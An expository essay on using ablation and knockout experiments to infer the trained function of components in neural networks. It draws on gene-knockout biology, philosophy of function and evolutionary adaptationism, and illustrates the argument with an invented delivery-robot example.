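# Ablation and Knockout Tests of Whether a Learned Mechanism Serves a Trained Function

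## What an ablation test is and the inference it supports

In an ablation test, researchers remove one part of a trained neural network, or replace that part's output with something uninformative, and measure which behaviours get worse. Physiologists have cut away pieces of animal brains for the same purpose for over two hundred years, and geneticists do something similar when they disable a gene. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits Newell with first applying the word "ablation" to technical systems. Many machine-learning papers also report an "ablation study", in which engineers drop a design choice and train the system again. This is a different experiment because it compares two trained networks rather than one network with and without a part.

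People use ablation to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. They want to know what a part does for the network now, and whether training produced or kept the part because of that effect. If it did, the effect is the part's trained function. For example, two robots might each have a part that brings them to their charger. One robot might have the part because reaching the charger earned reward, and the other for a different reason, but the two could look identical when tested.

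### Networks, training and parts

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An input, such as an image or text, enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the output to the next layer, which does much the same. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed when the network is in use.

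A new network has random weights and does nothing useful. Training improves the weights by means of a score. Where there is a right answer, the score is a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from that answer. Gradient descent, the standard method, works out for each weight $w$ how steeply the loss $L$ would rise if $w$ rose a little, and moves $w$ a small step the other way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

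Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and training repeats the step a very large number of times. In reinforcement learning, the network acts without a right answer to copy, and a program or a person scores the outcome with a reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

Developers train large language models in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further, using worked examples, ratings of the model's answers and tasks with checkable results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Anyone who claims that training built part of a language model therefore also needs to say which stage built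 it.

A component is any piece of the network that an experimenter can alter alone. It can be as small as one neuron, the unit that produces a single activation. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the usual larger components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. There are far fewer of these than there are neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons inside the blocks. A component can also be a direction, a fixed pattern across many activations, because a concept may not correspond to any single neuron.

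### Gene knockouts, and how far the parallel goes

A gene knockout permanently disables one gene in an organism. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, researchers make knockout mice by taking stem cells from a four-day-old embryo and inserting artificial DNA whose ends match the DNA on either side of the target gene. The cell's own machinery detects the match and swaps the gene for the inert replacement. The researchers inject the altered cells into other embryos, which grow into mice with a mixture of altered and normal tissue. They then crossbreed these mice until they have animals in which both copies of the gene are disabled in every tissue. Any difference between these animals and normal mice is evidence about what the gene does. This evidence is incomplete, because about 15 percent of knockouts die before adulthood and some genes do one job in the embryo and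 another in the adult.

A conditional knockout avoids this problem by disabling the gene only in chosen cells, or only from a chosen time. The usual technique uses Cre, an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. Cre cuts out any DNA between two copies of a short marker sequence called loxP. *New Genetic Technologies in Alcohol Research* describes how researchers cross two strains of mice. One strain carries Cre under the control of a genetic switch that turns on only in certain cells or at certain ages, and the other carries the target gene with a loxP marker on each side. Their offspring lose the gene wherever the switch turns on and keep it everywhere else. The method depends on the switch being as selective as the researchers think it is.

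Network researchers have borrowed the term "knockout", and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, uses it as another name for ablation. The component corresponds to the gene, the behaviour to the trait, and the intact network to the normal mouse. Ablation is closer to a conditional knockout than to an ordinary one, because the network completes its training with the component in place and loses it only for the test, like a mouse that grows up normally and loses the gene as an adult. To imitate an ordinary knockout, researchers would have to stop the component from forming during training.

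In most practical respects, removing part of a network is easier than knocking out a gene in a mouse. Because a network is a file, researchers can copy it exactly, remove a part from the copy, run it on a million inputs, then put the part back and remove a different one, which they can't do with a mouse. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) adds that there is no recording noise, that every connection strength is visible, and that laboratories can all study the same network, so one group can check another's claim about a neuron on that very neuron. A network can also serve as its own control, whereas a mouse experimenter has to compare one group of animals with another and separate the effect of the gene from ordinary variation between individuals.

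Biologists can check whether related species have the same structure and what it does in them, whereas conventional artificial networks, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out, lack true inheritance and developmental constraints. But a network's developers can save copies from every stage of training and rerun the training with one thing changed, neither of which a biologist can do with a mouse.

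### The four premises

Call the removed part M and the behaviour B. To get from an ablation result to a trained function takes four premises.

1. Removing M lowers B.
2. B falls more than other behaviours do, and more than it falls after an equal removal elsewhere in the network.
3. The fall comes from the absence of M's contribution, and not from damage done by the intervention.
4. Training built or kept M because M produced B.

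Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that M contributes to B in the network as it now stands. Philosophers call this contribution a causal-role function. Only premise 4 concerns how M came to be there, so the conclusion that B is M's trained function depends on it.

An invented case shows what it takes to establish each one. A delivery robot carries parcels around an office building, and a network that learned by reinforcement learning controls it. Between deliveries the robot drives to its charger and docks. Researchers notice a dozen neurons that become active whenever it sets off for the charger, and suspect that they have found a "reach the charger" component. (All the robot's numbers are made up.)

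They set the dozen neurons to zero and release the robot a hundred times. It docks in 31 runs, down from 96. This drop is premise 1, and it is more informative than the original observation because neurons can be active during a behaviour without contributing to it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, connect such experiments to the interventionist account of causation. On that account, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while every other variable in the system stays fixed.

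A robot with a jammed wheel would also fail to dock, so premise 2 needs two comparisons. On deliveries, the robot without M succeeds in 94 runs out of 100, against 97 before. And when the researchers zero a different dozen neurons in the same layer, docking drops only to 93. So far so good for the robot. Li and Subramani made both kinds of comparison on five language models and six tasks, with less happy results. For most tasks, removing the heads and blocks that mattered most did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing the heads and blocks picked out for a different task did nearly as much harm. With one of their two selection methods the gap was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, and with the other 5.4. A researcher who stopped after the random comparison could easily have announced an "addition circuit" while holding general-purpose machinery. (Individual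 neurons did better: removing a task's own neurons hurt it far more than removing another task's.)

Passing both comparisons does not settle how to describe B. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip from an early Atari console and disabled its transistors one at a time, checking whether three games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but their function was not specific to that game. Each does a small general job, for instance in a circuit that adds numbers, and three games were too few to reveal this.

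The same mistake is possible with the delivery robot. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) studied a real network that steers a metal loop along a bent wire. They zeroed groups of neurons in one layer, one group at a time, and found that each removal shifted the movement in a single direction regardless of the input image. If M is a similar group that steers the robot left, removing it will make docking fail in any building where the charger is on the left. To check for this, the researchers should move the charger to the opposite wall and repeat the test.

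Docking may also fail because the later layers of the robot's network have never received zeros from M with the charger in view, and produce nonsense in response. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about both zeros and average values, since either can push activations outside their normal range and make a neuron's importance hard to tell from an artefact. Its main experiments instead use the value that the neuron takes on a contrasting input. A rerun on one model with all three replacements gave the same pattern each time. Performance on a given kind of task fell more when its own neurons were ablated than when another kind's were. The equivalent for the robot is to replace M's activations with ones that M produced during an ordinary delivery. Premise 3 looks sound if the robot then drives past the charger and carries on normally. Spinning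 on the spot would mostly show how the robot behaves when its network is disrupted, so it would give little support to premise 3.

One of the best-known conditional knockouts in neuroscience went wrong on these points. Tsien and colleagues deleted NMDA receptors, proteins that let connections between neurons strengthen, preferentially from one region of the mouse hippocampus. The mice were bad at learning where a hidden platform lay in a pool of water. *Hippocampal NMDA receptors are important for behavioural inhibition* (Taylor, Bus and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the field took this as almost irrefutable proof that the brain stores spatial memories by strengthening connections in that region. But the deletion had spread beyond that region. The review *Can N-Methyl-D-Aspartate Receptor Hypofunction in Schizophrenia Be Localized* reports that the Cre switch was later found active in the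 vast majority of excitatory cells of the hippocampus and neocortex.

Mice with a much tighter deletion learned the platform's position as well as normal mice did. They chose wrongly between two identical beacons, but only when they started close to the decoy. With both beacons gone, they searched the correct part of the pool as much as normal mice, so they knew where the platform had been. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the receptors help the animal hold back a strong habitual response, in this case the urge to swim to the nearest beacon. The original experimenters had removed more than M and had probably identified the wrong B. Even the tighter deletion had the side effect of wasting a layer of hippocampal cells.

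Even if the robot passes every check so far, two training histories would still fit the results. In the first, the designers rewarded a charged battery as well as delivered parcels, so runs that included docking scored higher and training strengthened M. In the second, charging earned no reward and the battery never ran down. The training building had pick-up counters, each with an infrared beacon, and a robot without a parcel got its next one sooner if it drove to a beacon. The new building has no counters, and its only beacon is on the charger, so M now brings the robot to the charger and has no other visible effect.

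Removing M could give the same results under both histories, so repeating the ablation in the same building won't show which history is true. In the second history, M's trained function is to reach pick-up counters, and it reaches the charger only by an accident of the new building. The researchers need to know what earned reward during training, whether M formed in the saved copies of the network around the time docking began to earn reward, and whether M still forms if they retrain with no reward for charging. The answer also helps predict what the robot will do. If a pick-up counter is installed next to the lift, a robot with the second history may well sit there until its battery dies.

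### The reverse inference

Researchers also remove M, see no loss in B, and conclude that M has no function in producing B. This inference fails much more easily than inferring a function from a loss.

The most common problem is redundancy, where another part can do the removed part's job. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes an artificial system of 24 components with preassigned roles, including three redundant pairs. Removing one member of a pair has little effect, but removing both disables the whole module. *ApproxBrain* (2026) notes the same problem in the search for circuits in artificial networks, where parts that look unimportant individually can be jointly necessary. The delivery robot might still dock in 95 runs out of 100 after losing either M or a second group of neurons, but in only 12 after losing both. The wire-following network was somewhat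 robust in this way, since no single removal destroyed its ability to make a given movement. Remaining parts can also change after a removal and take over the lost function, which is a different process from redundancy but gives the same misleading result.

The test may also leave out the situation in which M matters. In Jonas and Kording's simulation, 1,565 of the chip's 3,510 transistors had no effect on any of the three games, but the engineers are unlikely to have filled nearly half the chip with transistors that do nothing. Geneticists know this problem well, and NHGRI lists knockouts that produce no observable change among the standard drawbacks of the technique.

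A null result can still be informative when the experimenters rule out other explanations for it, as they did for the mice with the tighter deletion. They included a group with damage to the hippocampus itself, which confirmed that the pool task depends on that structure. On the final search test, the knockout mice spent more time in the correct quadrant than normal mice did, so an insensitive test can't explain why no deficit appeared. This is decent evidence that learning this task does not require these receptors, but only weak evidence about other kinds of learning.

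Even a null result as good as that would have no bearing on premise 4. Training might have built M for docking early on, then built a better mechanism for reaching the charger and left M in place, unused. Removing M would then not impair the robot's performance, but docking would still be the reason M exists.

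## Two meanings of function: what a part does and what it was selected for

A docking mechanism that the robot no longer uses still has a function in one sense, but not in another. Philosophers of biology have argued about these two senses since the 1970s, usually with the heart as their example. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Nearly everyone agrees that pumping is its function and that the sound is a by-product, which exists only because it is linked to something useful.

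Removing the heart can't show that its function is to circulate blood and that its thumping is a by-product, because removal stops both. The loss of the sound satisfies premises 1 to 3 as well as the loss of circulation does. Removing the spleen doesn't stop the thumping, and the silence results from the heart's absence rather than from surgical damage. To tell the function from the by-product, we need an account of what a function is.

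### What a part contributes now

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, treats a function as a piece of an explanation. Someone wants to know how a system manages to do something complicated, and the answer lists simpler things that the parts can do and how they fit together. One of Cummins's examples is an assembly line. A worker may be able to whistle, lift boxes and tighten bolts, but the worker's function on the line is whichever of these abilities helps explain how the line makes its product. Slightly simplified, the definition is this:

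> Relative to an analysis $A$ of a system $s$'s capacity to do $\psi$, a part $x$ has the function of doing $\phi$ in $s$ if $x$ can do $\phi$ in $s$ and $A$ adequately explains the capacity for $\psi$ partly by citing $x$'s capacity for $\phi$.

For the heart, $\psi$ is the transport of food, oxygen and waste around the body, and $\phi$ is the heart's pumping. For the delivery robot, $\psi$ might be the ability to dock, and $\phi$ might be the conversion of the beacon's position in the camera image into a steering command.

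The definition does not strictly exclude the heart's sound. Cummins describes an analysis in which each part of the circulatory system makes its own noise, the noises add up to a "circulatory noise", and the heart contributes the throb. This analysis is true but of little interest. For Cummins, an analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, so that much of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. Explaining a big noise by smaller noises does badly by this standard. Cummins accepts that this makes functions a matter of degree, and grants in a footnote that "noise-maker" would sound perfectly natural if heart sounds turned out to matter in psychology.

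A causal-role function depends on which capacity we want to explain and how we analyse it, and even a precise intervention with a real effect may not settle either. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) gives an example from the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Experimenters tagged the cells that were active while mice explored one box, then used light to reactivate those cells while the mice received shocks in a different box. The mice later froze in the first box, where nobody had shocked them. The experimenters concluded that the cells store a memory of the box. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the results, including storing part of the memory, pointing to a memory stored in the cortex, and keeping similar memories apart. At least two of the six are incompatible with each other.

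A part can also have a causal-role function without being necessary. Cummins's left kidney removes waste from his blood, although his body would manage well without it. Philosophers who define a function as something the organism can't do without have to say that the left kidney has none. On Cummins's account, a component may have a function even if removing it changes nothing.

Most research on the insides of neural networks looks for functions of this kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the search for falsifiable causal explanations of a model that refer to its real internal mechanisms. The definition does not mention how the mechanisms got there. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend that researchers study networks as biologists study organisms.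 Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a label reading "phone" stuck to it. Researchers explained the mistake by finding neurons that respond to both images and text.

This finding helps predict where CLIP will go wrong, but it does not show whether training favoured these neurons because they respond to written labels. That seems likely, since words visible in a photograph often reappear in its caption, but the evidence would have to come from the training data and the course of training.

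### Why the part is there

Larry Wright began from this second question in 1973. On his analysis, the function of $X$ is $Z$ if $X$ is there because it does $Z$ and $Z$ is a result of $X$'s being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why they are there.

Cummins thought this was a muddle. According to *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, the objection is that a heart can't pump until it exists, so pumping can't explain why it exists. Cummins makes an exception for artefacts, whose presence we can explain by a designer's reasons. A sundial's pointer is there because somebody believed it would cast a useful shadow. But suppose a lump of masonry fell onto a mosaic when an old building collapsed, and local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. Their use of the shadow doesn't explain how the masonry got there.

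Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander answered the objection in the 1980s and 1990s by appealing to the part's ancestors. My heart's pumping can't explain why I have a heart, but the pumping of earlier hearts can, because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. Garson (2024) makes the same point with zebras in *Functions and Populations*. Stripes deter biting flies, and zebras have stripes today partly because this helped striped zebras out-reproduce stripeless ones in the past. A part's selected-effect function is the past effect that explains, through selection, why the part is there now.

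This account allows for malfunction. A heart in cardiac arrest can't pump, but pumping is still its function because its history is unchanged. On Cummins's definition, $\phi$ is a part's function only if the part can do $\phi$, so a heart that has permanently stopped no longer has the function of pumping.

Bringing in selection also fixes a flaw in Wright's analysis. In 1976 Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist working with a hose of poisonous gas that springs a leak. The gas knocks the scientist out before he can mend it. The leak persists because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a result of the leak, so Wright's analysis implies that releasing gas is the leak's function. Requiring selection avoids this conclusion, because no leaks competed and none left descendants.

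Defining a trait's function by its history of selection requires deciding how far back to look. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has maintained it recently. By this definition, the remnant of an eye in a blind cave fish has no function. Selection favored eyes in the fish's distant ancestors because seeing helped them, but it has done nothing to maintain sight in the dark. Garson includes the same restriction in the standard theory, on which a trait's function is what it was "selected for recently".

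### The ENCODE dispute

The two meanings of function caused confusion in biology in 2012, when the ENCODE consortium, a large international project to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, announced that it had assigned biochemical functions to about 80 percent of the genome. News reports declared the end of "junk DNA". ENCODE had counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it took part in at least one of several biochemical events in at least one type of cell, such as being copied into RNA or having a protein attach to it.

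Critics, among them Dan Graur and W. Ford Doolittle, looked for evidence of selection. When selection maintains a sequence, it removes harmful mutations, so the sequence changes more slowly from species to species than unprotected DNA does. Estimates based on this test put the functional share of the genome at roughly a tenth. For example, ENCODE counts the remains of an ancient virus in our DNA if cells still copy them into RNA, but the evolutionary test excludes them if they have collected mutations as fast as unprotected DNA. Both measurements can be correct, because ENCODE records what the DNA does and the evolutionary test records whether selection has kept it for doing something. Garson cites Doolittle's paper as a demonstration of how biologists conflate the two meanings.

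Doolittle also asked what the ENCODE method would find in other animals. A pufferfish has about an eighth as much DNA as a human, and some lungfish have more than ten times as much as a human. If the amount of "functional" DNA rose with genome size, either a lungfish needs far more working DNA than a pufferfish, or the method detects a lot of activity that does nothing for the animal.

ENCODE's test for function was even looser than Cummins's, because a protein can bind to DNA without helping the cell do anything. An equivalent test for neural networks would count a neuron as functional if it activates on at least one input, and nearly all neurons would pass. Ablation is stricter because it tests whether behaviour changes when a component is removed. This makes it a better measure of what the component contributes now, but it can't settle an ENCODE-style disagreement about what the component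 was selected for.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Selected-effect theorists usually allow "some other similar process" besides natural selection to confer functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* lists training, evolution and learning as such processes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection and concludes that the function of a particular weight configuration depends on its role in minimising the loss.

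That last claim is too coarse to help much. Every useful part of a network lowers the loss, just as every useful organ helps an animal survive, yet the heart and the liver have different functions. A description of a part's trained function has to specify the effect through which the part lowered the loss, such as bringing the robot to its charger.

A more basic objection is that gradient descent adjusts a single network, and nothing in it reproduces. In the zebra story, striped and stripeless animals both existed, and one kind left more offspring. The derivatives used in training describe slightly different networks, but nobody builds and tests those networks. Elliott Sober holds, and Garson agrees, that selection explains why stripes are common among zebras, not why one particular zebra has them. If so, selection cannot explain why a single network has a mechanism, because there is no population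 in which the mechanism could become common.

When developers train several networks, keep the best and make thousands of copies of it, they are doing something closer to breeding. But this selects among whole networks over very few rounds, so it could not have built the detailed mechanisms inside them.

In *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, Garson (2016) argues that a trait's function is an activity that led to the trait's being reproduced or retained better than others in a population. Garson thinks it is arbitrary to require reproduction. Neurons do not have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and Garson considers this enough to give them a new function. Garson also counts trial-and-error learning as a source of new functions, as when a baby discovers that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quieter one.

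Critics replied that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet resisting erosion is not the function of their hardness. Garson first answered that the rocks are not a population because they don't affect one another's survival. The critics then changed the example to rocks in a tumbler, which do affect one another's survival. Garson's 2024 version requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using common resources. The rocks in the tumbler don't meet the second requirement, because they damage one another without using anything up.

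Parts of a network arguably do share a resource, namely the error that remains to be corrected. Suppose two groups of neurons could each learn to bring the robot to its charger. Once the first group does this reliably, little error remains, so training barely changes the second.

Garson's theory fits networks less well than it fits brains, which lose neurons and connections. A network normally finishes training with as many weights as it had at the start, and only their values have changed. To find a population, Garson would have to count possible arrangements of values as individuals, and most of those never existed. The theory fits better when developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. A weight then stays large only if the loss gradient keeps increasing its size, which is much more like retention. Reinforcement learning also fits fairly well, because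 a robot produces different actions and training favours some of them. But the competition is still between behaviours, and a gradient calculation is needed to adjust the parts according to the result.

**Stabilisation by learning.** In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that producing an outcome can be a system's function if the system produces it robustly, in a range of circumstances, and if the outcome's consequences have stabilised the behaviour. A simple case is a rat that keeps pressing a lever because pressing has brought food. This account does not require a population. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* counts Shea's book among the successful applications of this family of theories to artificial networks. Shea's account fits the first of the robot's two possible histories well, in which the reward for docking stabilised that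 behaviour.

This account suits pretraining less well. A language model's prediction of the next word has no consequences beyond a comparison with the real text, so feedback can stabilise only agreement with that text. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes a similar point. Theories that tie meaning to selection gained credibility by explaining animals that selection had shaped for feeding and fleeing, whereas training shapes language models for linguistic adequacy. In Cojocariu's view, a model's connection to the world comes secondhand from its human raters.

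This is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that a part of a language model has the function of, say, tracking the truth. It is a weaker reason to deny that the part has any function, since training may still have built it because it helped predict text.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection can occur without a population or reproduction. It needs a system whose features vary at random, whose states last for different lengths of time, and whose current state is about as lasting as its recent ones. Arthur's model case, adapted from Richard Dawkins and Neander, is a single lock that does not reproduce. It has 23 wheels, each showing a letter, which must together spell a given phrase. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about $10^{25}$ years on average to produce the phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, it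 takes about ten minutes.

Arthur then applies the conditions to gradient descent. The network is the system, and its weights are the features. Variation comes from using a random sample of the training data at each step. Weights far from their best values get large gradients and change quickly, while weights near their best values change slowly and so last longer. A small step size keeps each state similar to the one before. Rocks on a beach don't meet the conditions because the sea only filters the rocks already there and nothing produces new variation, so Arthur can exclude them without Garson's clause about resources.

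The obvious difficulty is that gradient descent does not vary the weights at random. It moves them in the direction that lowers the loss. Arthur answers that selective breeding also controls variation, and we still call it selection. But a breeder picks the best puppies from a litter that chance has already made different, and rejects the rest. Gradient descent works out an improvement and makes it, so most of the adaptation comes from the variation itself and very little is left for selection to do. (Arthur says that the application to neural networks is there mostly to stimulate ideas.)

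A second problem is that Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state last longer, which can include features that do nothing useful. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, and it is called "dead" if this happens on every training input. No gradient reaches a dead neuron's incoming weights, so without weight decay they never change again, even though they do nothing. As with Boorse's leaking hose, the fault persists because it blocks the process that would repair it.

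None of the three replies makes gradient descent a clear case of selection. Fortunately, premise 4 does not need one. It needs M's effects to be part of the reason that M is there, and gradient descent can meet that condition whatever we call it. A small step changes the loss, measured on the data for that step, by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

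where the sum runs over all the weights. Each term is one weight's share of the improvement, and adding up the terms for M's weights gives M's share. If M's share was large while the robot was learning to dock, and the loss fell because M made docking more likely, then docking helps explain why M's weights have the values they have. This also explains why this particular network contains M, which is more than Sober thinks natural selection can do for a particular zebra.

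Staying dead does not count as a dead neuron's trained function, because its gradient terms are zero. The terms for a useful part also become small once training has finished shaping it. But if the useful part's weights were perturbed, further training would push them back, which it would not do for a dead neuron. So a trained function can have the same explanatory structure as a selected-effect function without implying that a network evolves.

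### Three hard cases

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally assembling an exact physical copy of him. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) notes that a creature with no evolutionary history has no selected-for functions, and calls this arguably a bad result for the theory. The equivalent for a network is a file of random numbers that happen to match the delivery robot's weights. If there are a million weights of 16 bits each, the odds of a match are one in $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$, so the case doesn't matter in practice.

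Researchers who zeroed M in the copy would see docking fall exactly as far as it did in the original. Every other test would match too, because the two networks are the same calculation. M has the same causal-role function in both. But training built M in the original, and in the copy nothing did. It follows that no set of ablations on a finished network, however large, can establish premise 4 without evidence from somewhere else. (An ordinary copy of the file is different. It has its weights because training gave them to the original, so it shares the original's history.)

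The two robots would also behave identically for ever, even beside a pick-up counter that nobody has installed yet. Once the weights are fixed, then, training history has no further effect on what the robot does next. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* concedes that it can be useful to describe the thoughts of Davidson's accidental copy as if something had optimised them to fit the world, though their content would then no longer come from history. A similar as-if description is enough to predict the copied robot. Training history is still valuable for predicting the original, because nobody can test it in every building.

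The leftover docking mechanism M, which training built and then replaced, is a more realistic case. Under the older selected-effect accounts, docking is still M's function, but under Godfrey-Smith's account M has no function, like the cave fish's eye. The most accurate description is that training built M for docking but did not keep it for that purpose.

Removing M from the finished robot changes nothing, but that would be true whether M had never helped or was a working spare. Removing M from copies of the network saved during training is more informative, which is one reason Naomi Saphra and others want interpretability researchers to study training as well as its product. If the robot then fails to dock in the early copies but still docks in the late ones, docking once depended on M. We would still not know whether M formed because it was useful, or formed for another reason and happened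 to be useful for a while.

M's survival to the end of training is poor evidence that training pressure maintained it. An unused organ uses up food and slows an animal's growth, so there is some selection against it. But an unused group of weights doesn't increase the network's loss, so without weight decay it stays unchanged.

In practice, the most important case is language models, because developers train them in stages. Suppose that pretraining builds a part that becomes active when one speaker insults another, because detecting insults helps to predict the reply. Post-training then rewards politeness, and later layers start to use the same part to steer the model away from insults. When researchers remove the part from the finished model, the model becomes rude but its arithmetic is unaffected, so they report that they have found its politeness mechanism.

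The claim may well be right about the part's causal role, but it is wrong about why the part exists, because the part was there before anybody rewarded politeness. Repeating the ablation on the model from before post-training would reveal the older role, since the model would get worse at continuing a quarrel in a novel. Neither ablation would show whether post-training kept the part because it helped with politeness or merely left it alone.

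Comparing the part's weights before and after post-training would not settle this either. The weights might be unchanged because the part was already ideal for its new job, or because training altered only the layers that read from it. Developers also often penalise a model for departing from its pretrained behaviour, which could keep the weights from changing whether or not politeness depends on them.

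The part may even have two conflicting functions. Pretraining favoured it because it made insulting replies more accurate where the text called for them, and post-training may have favoured it because it helped prevent such replies. Garson accepts such conflicts. Evolution gave the brain's reward system the function of pursuing things like food and sex, and a person's own experience can give it the function of pursuing cocaine instead. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* makes the related claim that, after pretraining, a model's features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. A claim that a part is "for" politeness therefore has to specify a stage of training, and the ablation on the pretrained model is an easy first check on whether the specified stage is right.

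## Special design: the evidence biologists ask for before calling something an adaptation

Biologists have no saved copies of evolution's earlier stages, so they have to work largely from the animal as it is now. They ask whether its structure fits a particular job too well to be an accident.

### Williams's rule

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the evolutionary biologist George Williams called adaptation "a special and onerous concept" and argued that biologists should use it only where necessary. If physics or chance already explains an effect, they should not claim that selection favoured it.

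By this rule, a useful effect is not enough to show that something is an adaptation. A flying fish can't survive long in air, so it benefits from falling back into the sea. But gravity would bring it down whatever its build, so we have no reason to suppose that it has a mechanism for returning to the water. Williams does invoke selection to explain why the fish takes so long to come down, because it glides far too well for that to be luck.

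Networks have inevitable effects too. A language model's probabilities for the next word always add up to 1, which is convenient for users. But the last step of the calculation divides each word's score by the total, so an untrained model's probabilities add up to 1 as well.

Gravity does not settle another of Williams's examples, in which a fox pushes through fresh snow on its way to a hen house. The fox leaves a furrow that makes every later trip easier, and the energy it saves may keep it alive. Williams still denies that paws are for making paths, because running and walking fully explain the shape of a fox's legs and feet. Answering the question requires examining that shape, since removing the legs would stop the path-making whether or not they were adapted for it.

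Williams looks for enough "precision, economy, efficiency, etc." to rule out chance. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, credit Williams with a longer list that includes reliability and complexity. They treat a claim of adaptation as a claim that a trait with these qualities is very unlikely to have arisen by chance or as a by-product.

The standard example is the eye. *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, the closing chapter of Williams's 1966 book, quotes the theologian William Paley's description of it. The eye has transparent lenses in a mostly opaque body. A black membrane lies behind them, at exactly the distance where the lenses form a sharp image, and a large nerve connects the membrane to the brain. One of these features might be an accident, but it is very hard to believe that all of them are.

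Biologists can even recognize design before they know what it is for. Most fish have a lateral line, an organ that runs along the side of the body. Its complexity, and its constancy within groups of related fish, convinced biologists that it must do something useful, and they eventually found that it is a sense organ related to hearing. Schaller (2002), in *The Evidentiary Standard of Special Design is a Little Bit Like Heaven*, likewise values the idea of special design in psychology because it can lead to discoveries.

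Williams admitted that his book's arguments about design were informal, and he expected biologists to soon need standard criteria. Without them, two people can disagree about whether the same organ is precise enough to count as an adaptation.

### The by-product objection

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin thought biologists claimed adaptations much too freely, accepting plausible stories on weak evidence and often ignoring the alternatives. From the 1970s they compared such explanations to Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, in which the elephant gets its trunk from a tug-of-war with a crocodile.

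One alternative is that the trait is a by-product. Gould and Lewontin called such by-products spandrels, after the roughly triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome. Artists have filled these spaces with mosaics, but builders put up the arches to support the dome. Buss and colleagues point out that bones, for example, are white because they contain a lot of calcium, which selection presumably favoured for strength and not for colour.

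A trait may also be an exaptation, which arose for one reason and later acquired another use. The insult detector that post-training repurposed for politeness would be an example. A trait may also reflect a constraint, a limit on what evolution could have produced.

Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews (2003), in *Adaptationism*, reply that researchers can tell these cases apart if they apply suitable standards of evidence. They add that a by-product explanation needs evidence too, so its supporters have to test adaptive explanations and show that none accounts better for the trait's features. In a commentary on their article, Dickins describes this as making adaptation the experimental hypothesis and the alternatives the null hypotheses. Dickins accepts the logic but worries about the limits of researchers' imagination. Standards of evidence can't remove that worry, because researchers can't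 test an explanation they haven't thought of.

Examining structure can still help answer questions that ablation leaves open. Removing M from the delivery robot could not show whether training built M to reach the charger or to reach pick-up counters. Suppose that the charger accepts the robot from any angle, that a counter can load it only from the side, and that M always turns the robot side-on as it arrives. Because the turn is needed only at a counter, it is good evidence that training built M for counters. If M just drove the robot to the beacon and stopped, its structure would suit both jobs equally well, and the researchers would again have to look for training records.

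### Measuring design in a network

Precision is how closely a part's output matches what the job requires. For M, researchers could compare the steering angle it produces with the angle the robot needs, calculated from the geometry. They could then replace M's activations with values calculated the same way. If the robot still docks in about 96 runs out of 100, their description of M covers everything that matters for docking. If it docks far less often, M contributes something their description leaves out.

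To measure economy, researchers can count the neurons or directions that a mechanism uses, or sum its squared weights. A count of twelve neurons means little if hundreds of others also contribute to docking. To check for this, they reverse the usual ablation. They keep M and the layers that connect it to the camera and the wheels, remove as much of the rest as they can, and see whether the robot still docks.

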